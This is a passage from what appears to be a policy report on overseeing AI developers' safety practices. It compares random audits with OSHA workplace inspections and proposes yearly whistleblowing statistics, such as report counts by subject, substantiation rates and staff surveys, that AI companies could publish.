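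The research on targeting workplace inspections applies only partly to AI developers, because OSHA's predictions depend on thousands of past injuries and AI developers have no comparable record of catastrophes. Past injuries are an imperfect guide even in workplace safety. The Center for Progressive Reform published a criticism that targeting by injury rate alone sends inspectors to many firms that comply with the rules and misses others whose hazards haven't yet caused grave harm. Targeting AI developers by past harm would likewise miss hazards such as an untested model.

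AI developers could predict missed checks instead of injuries. Each required evaluation has a due date, so a company can count the late and missing ones and look for patterns. But auditors may then concentrate on lapses that are easy to count and neglect evaluations that staff ran on time but badly.

No one should expect a random audit at an AI developer to reduce harm by 9%, because OSHA inspectors can fine employers, while internal auditors can only report what they find. The more useful lesson is that unrequested inspections uncovered problems worth fixing, even though workers there could already complain.

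### What AI developers have published

AI developers publish almost nothing about how many safety concerns their staff raise or how many turn out to be justified. AIWI noted in December 2025 that Anthropic had once shared some information on the use of its reporting system informally, as part of a review with METR. Anthropic was also the first of these companies to commit publicly to monitoring and reviewing its reporting system, but it had not committed to publishing the results regularly.

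Some other companies publish statistics on whistleblowing cases. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54% of which did so, mostly in their annual reports. The US Office of Special Counsel publishes its numbers every year, even when they make it look overworked. AI developers should already have much of this information, since California law requires large developers to share reports with their directors every quarter.

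AIWI wants companies to publish how many reports they receive and resolve, the outcomes, the share of reports that are anonymous, complaints of retaliation, and what staff know and think about the reporting system. The table combines several of these with measures that research on fraud and workplaces has shown to be useful.

| Yearly figure | What it would help to show |
|---|---|
| Reports per 100 employees, by subject | Whether staff use the channel for safety concerns |
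| Reports substantiated, found to be wrong, and closed without a check | Whether the company closes cases for lack of evidence or lack of time |
| Median days from a report to the first check of records | Whether a review is likely to come in time |
| Share of reporters who leave within a year, compared with other staff | Whether speaking up damages careers |
| Confirmed breaches, by the channel that found each one first | What staff reports miss |
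| Share of staff who saw a required step skipped, and share of those who told someone | How many problems never reach the channel |

Report counts need to be broken down by subject, because an AI developer could truthfully announce 200 reports a year when none of them were about its models. In the data that Stubben and Welch analysed, 54.9% of reports were about human resources matters such as harassment, 8.1% were about workplace safety and only 0.7% were about accounting, even though Congress had required the channels because of accounting scandals.

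Companies may object that publishing the figures would expose the people who report. If a company receives three safety concerns in a year, colleagues might guess who raised them. The company could instead publish a range, such as "fewer than five", or combine several years' figures. A more serious danger is that readers will treat the company with the fewest reports as the safest, which would reward companies for discouraging complaints. Publishing the staff survey alongside the number of reports would help prevent this, because a company where many people saw skipped steps but few reported them would look bad.

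Random audits could also show what share of breaches staff report. Suppose auditors at one developer pick 40 of its 200 required evaluations at random and find eight missing. That suggests about 40 are missing in total. If staff had already reported two of the eight, that suggests they report roughly a quarter of missing evaluations, but with so few cases the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 65%. If the six companies that signed the White House accord all ran the same test, got similar results and pooled them, the range would narrow to between about 14% and 40%. The estimate would still leave out any model that a company had kept off its list.
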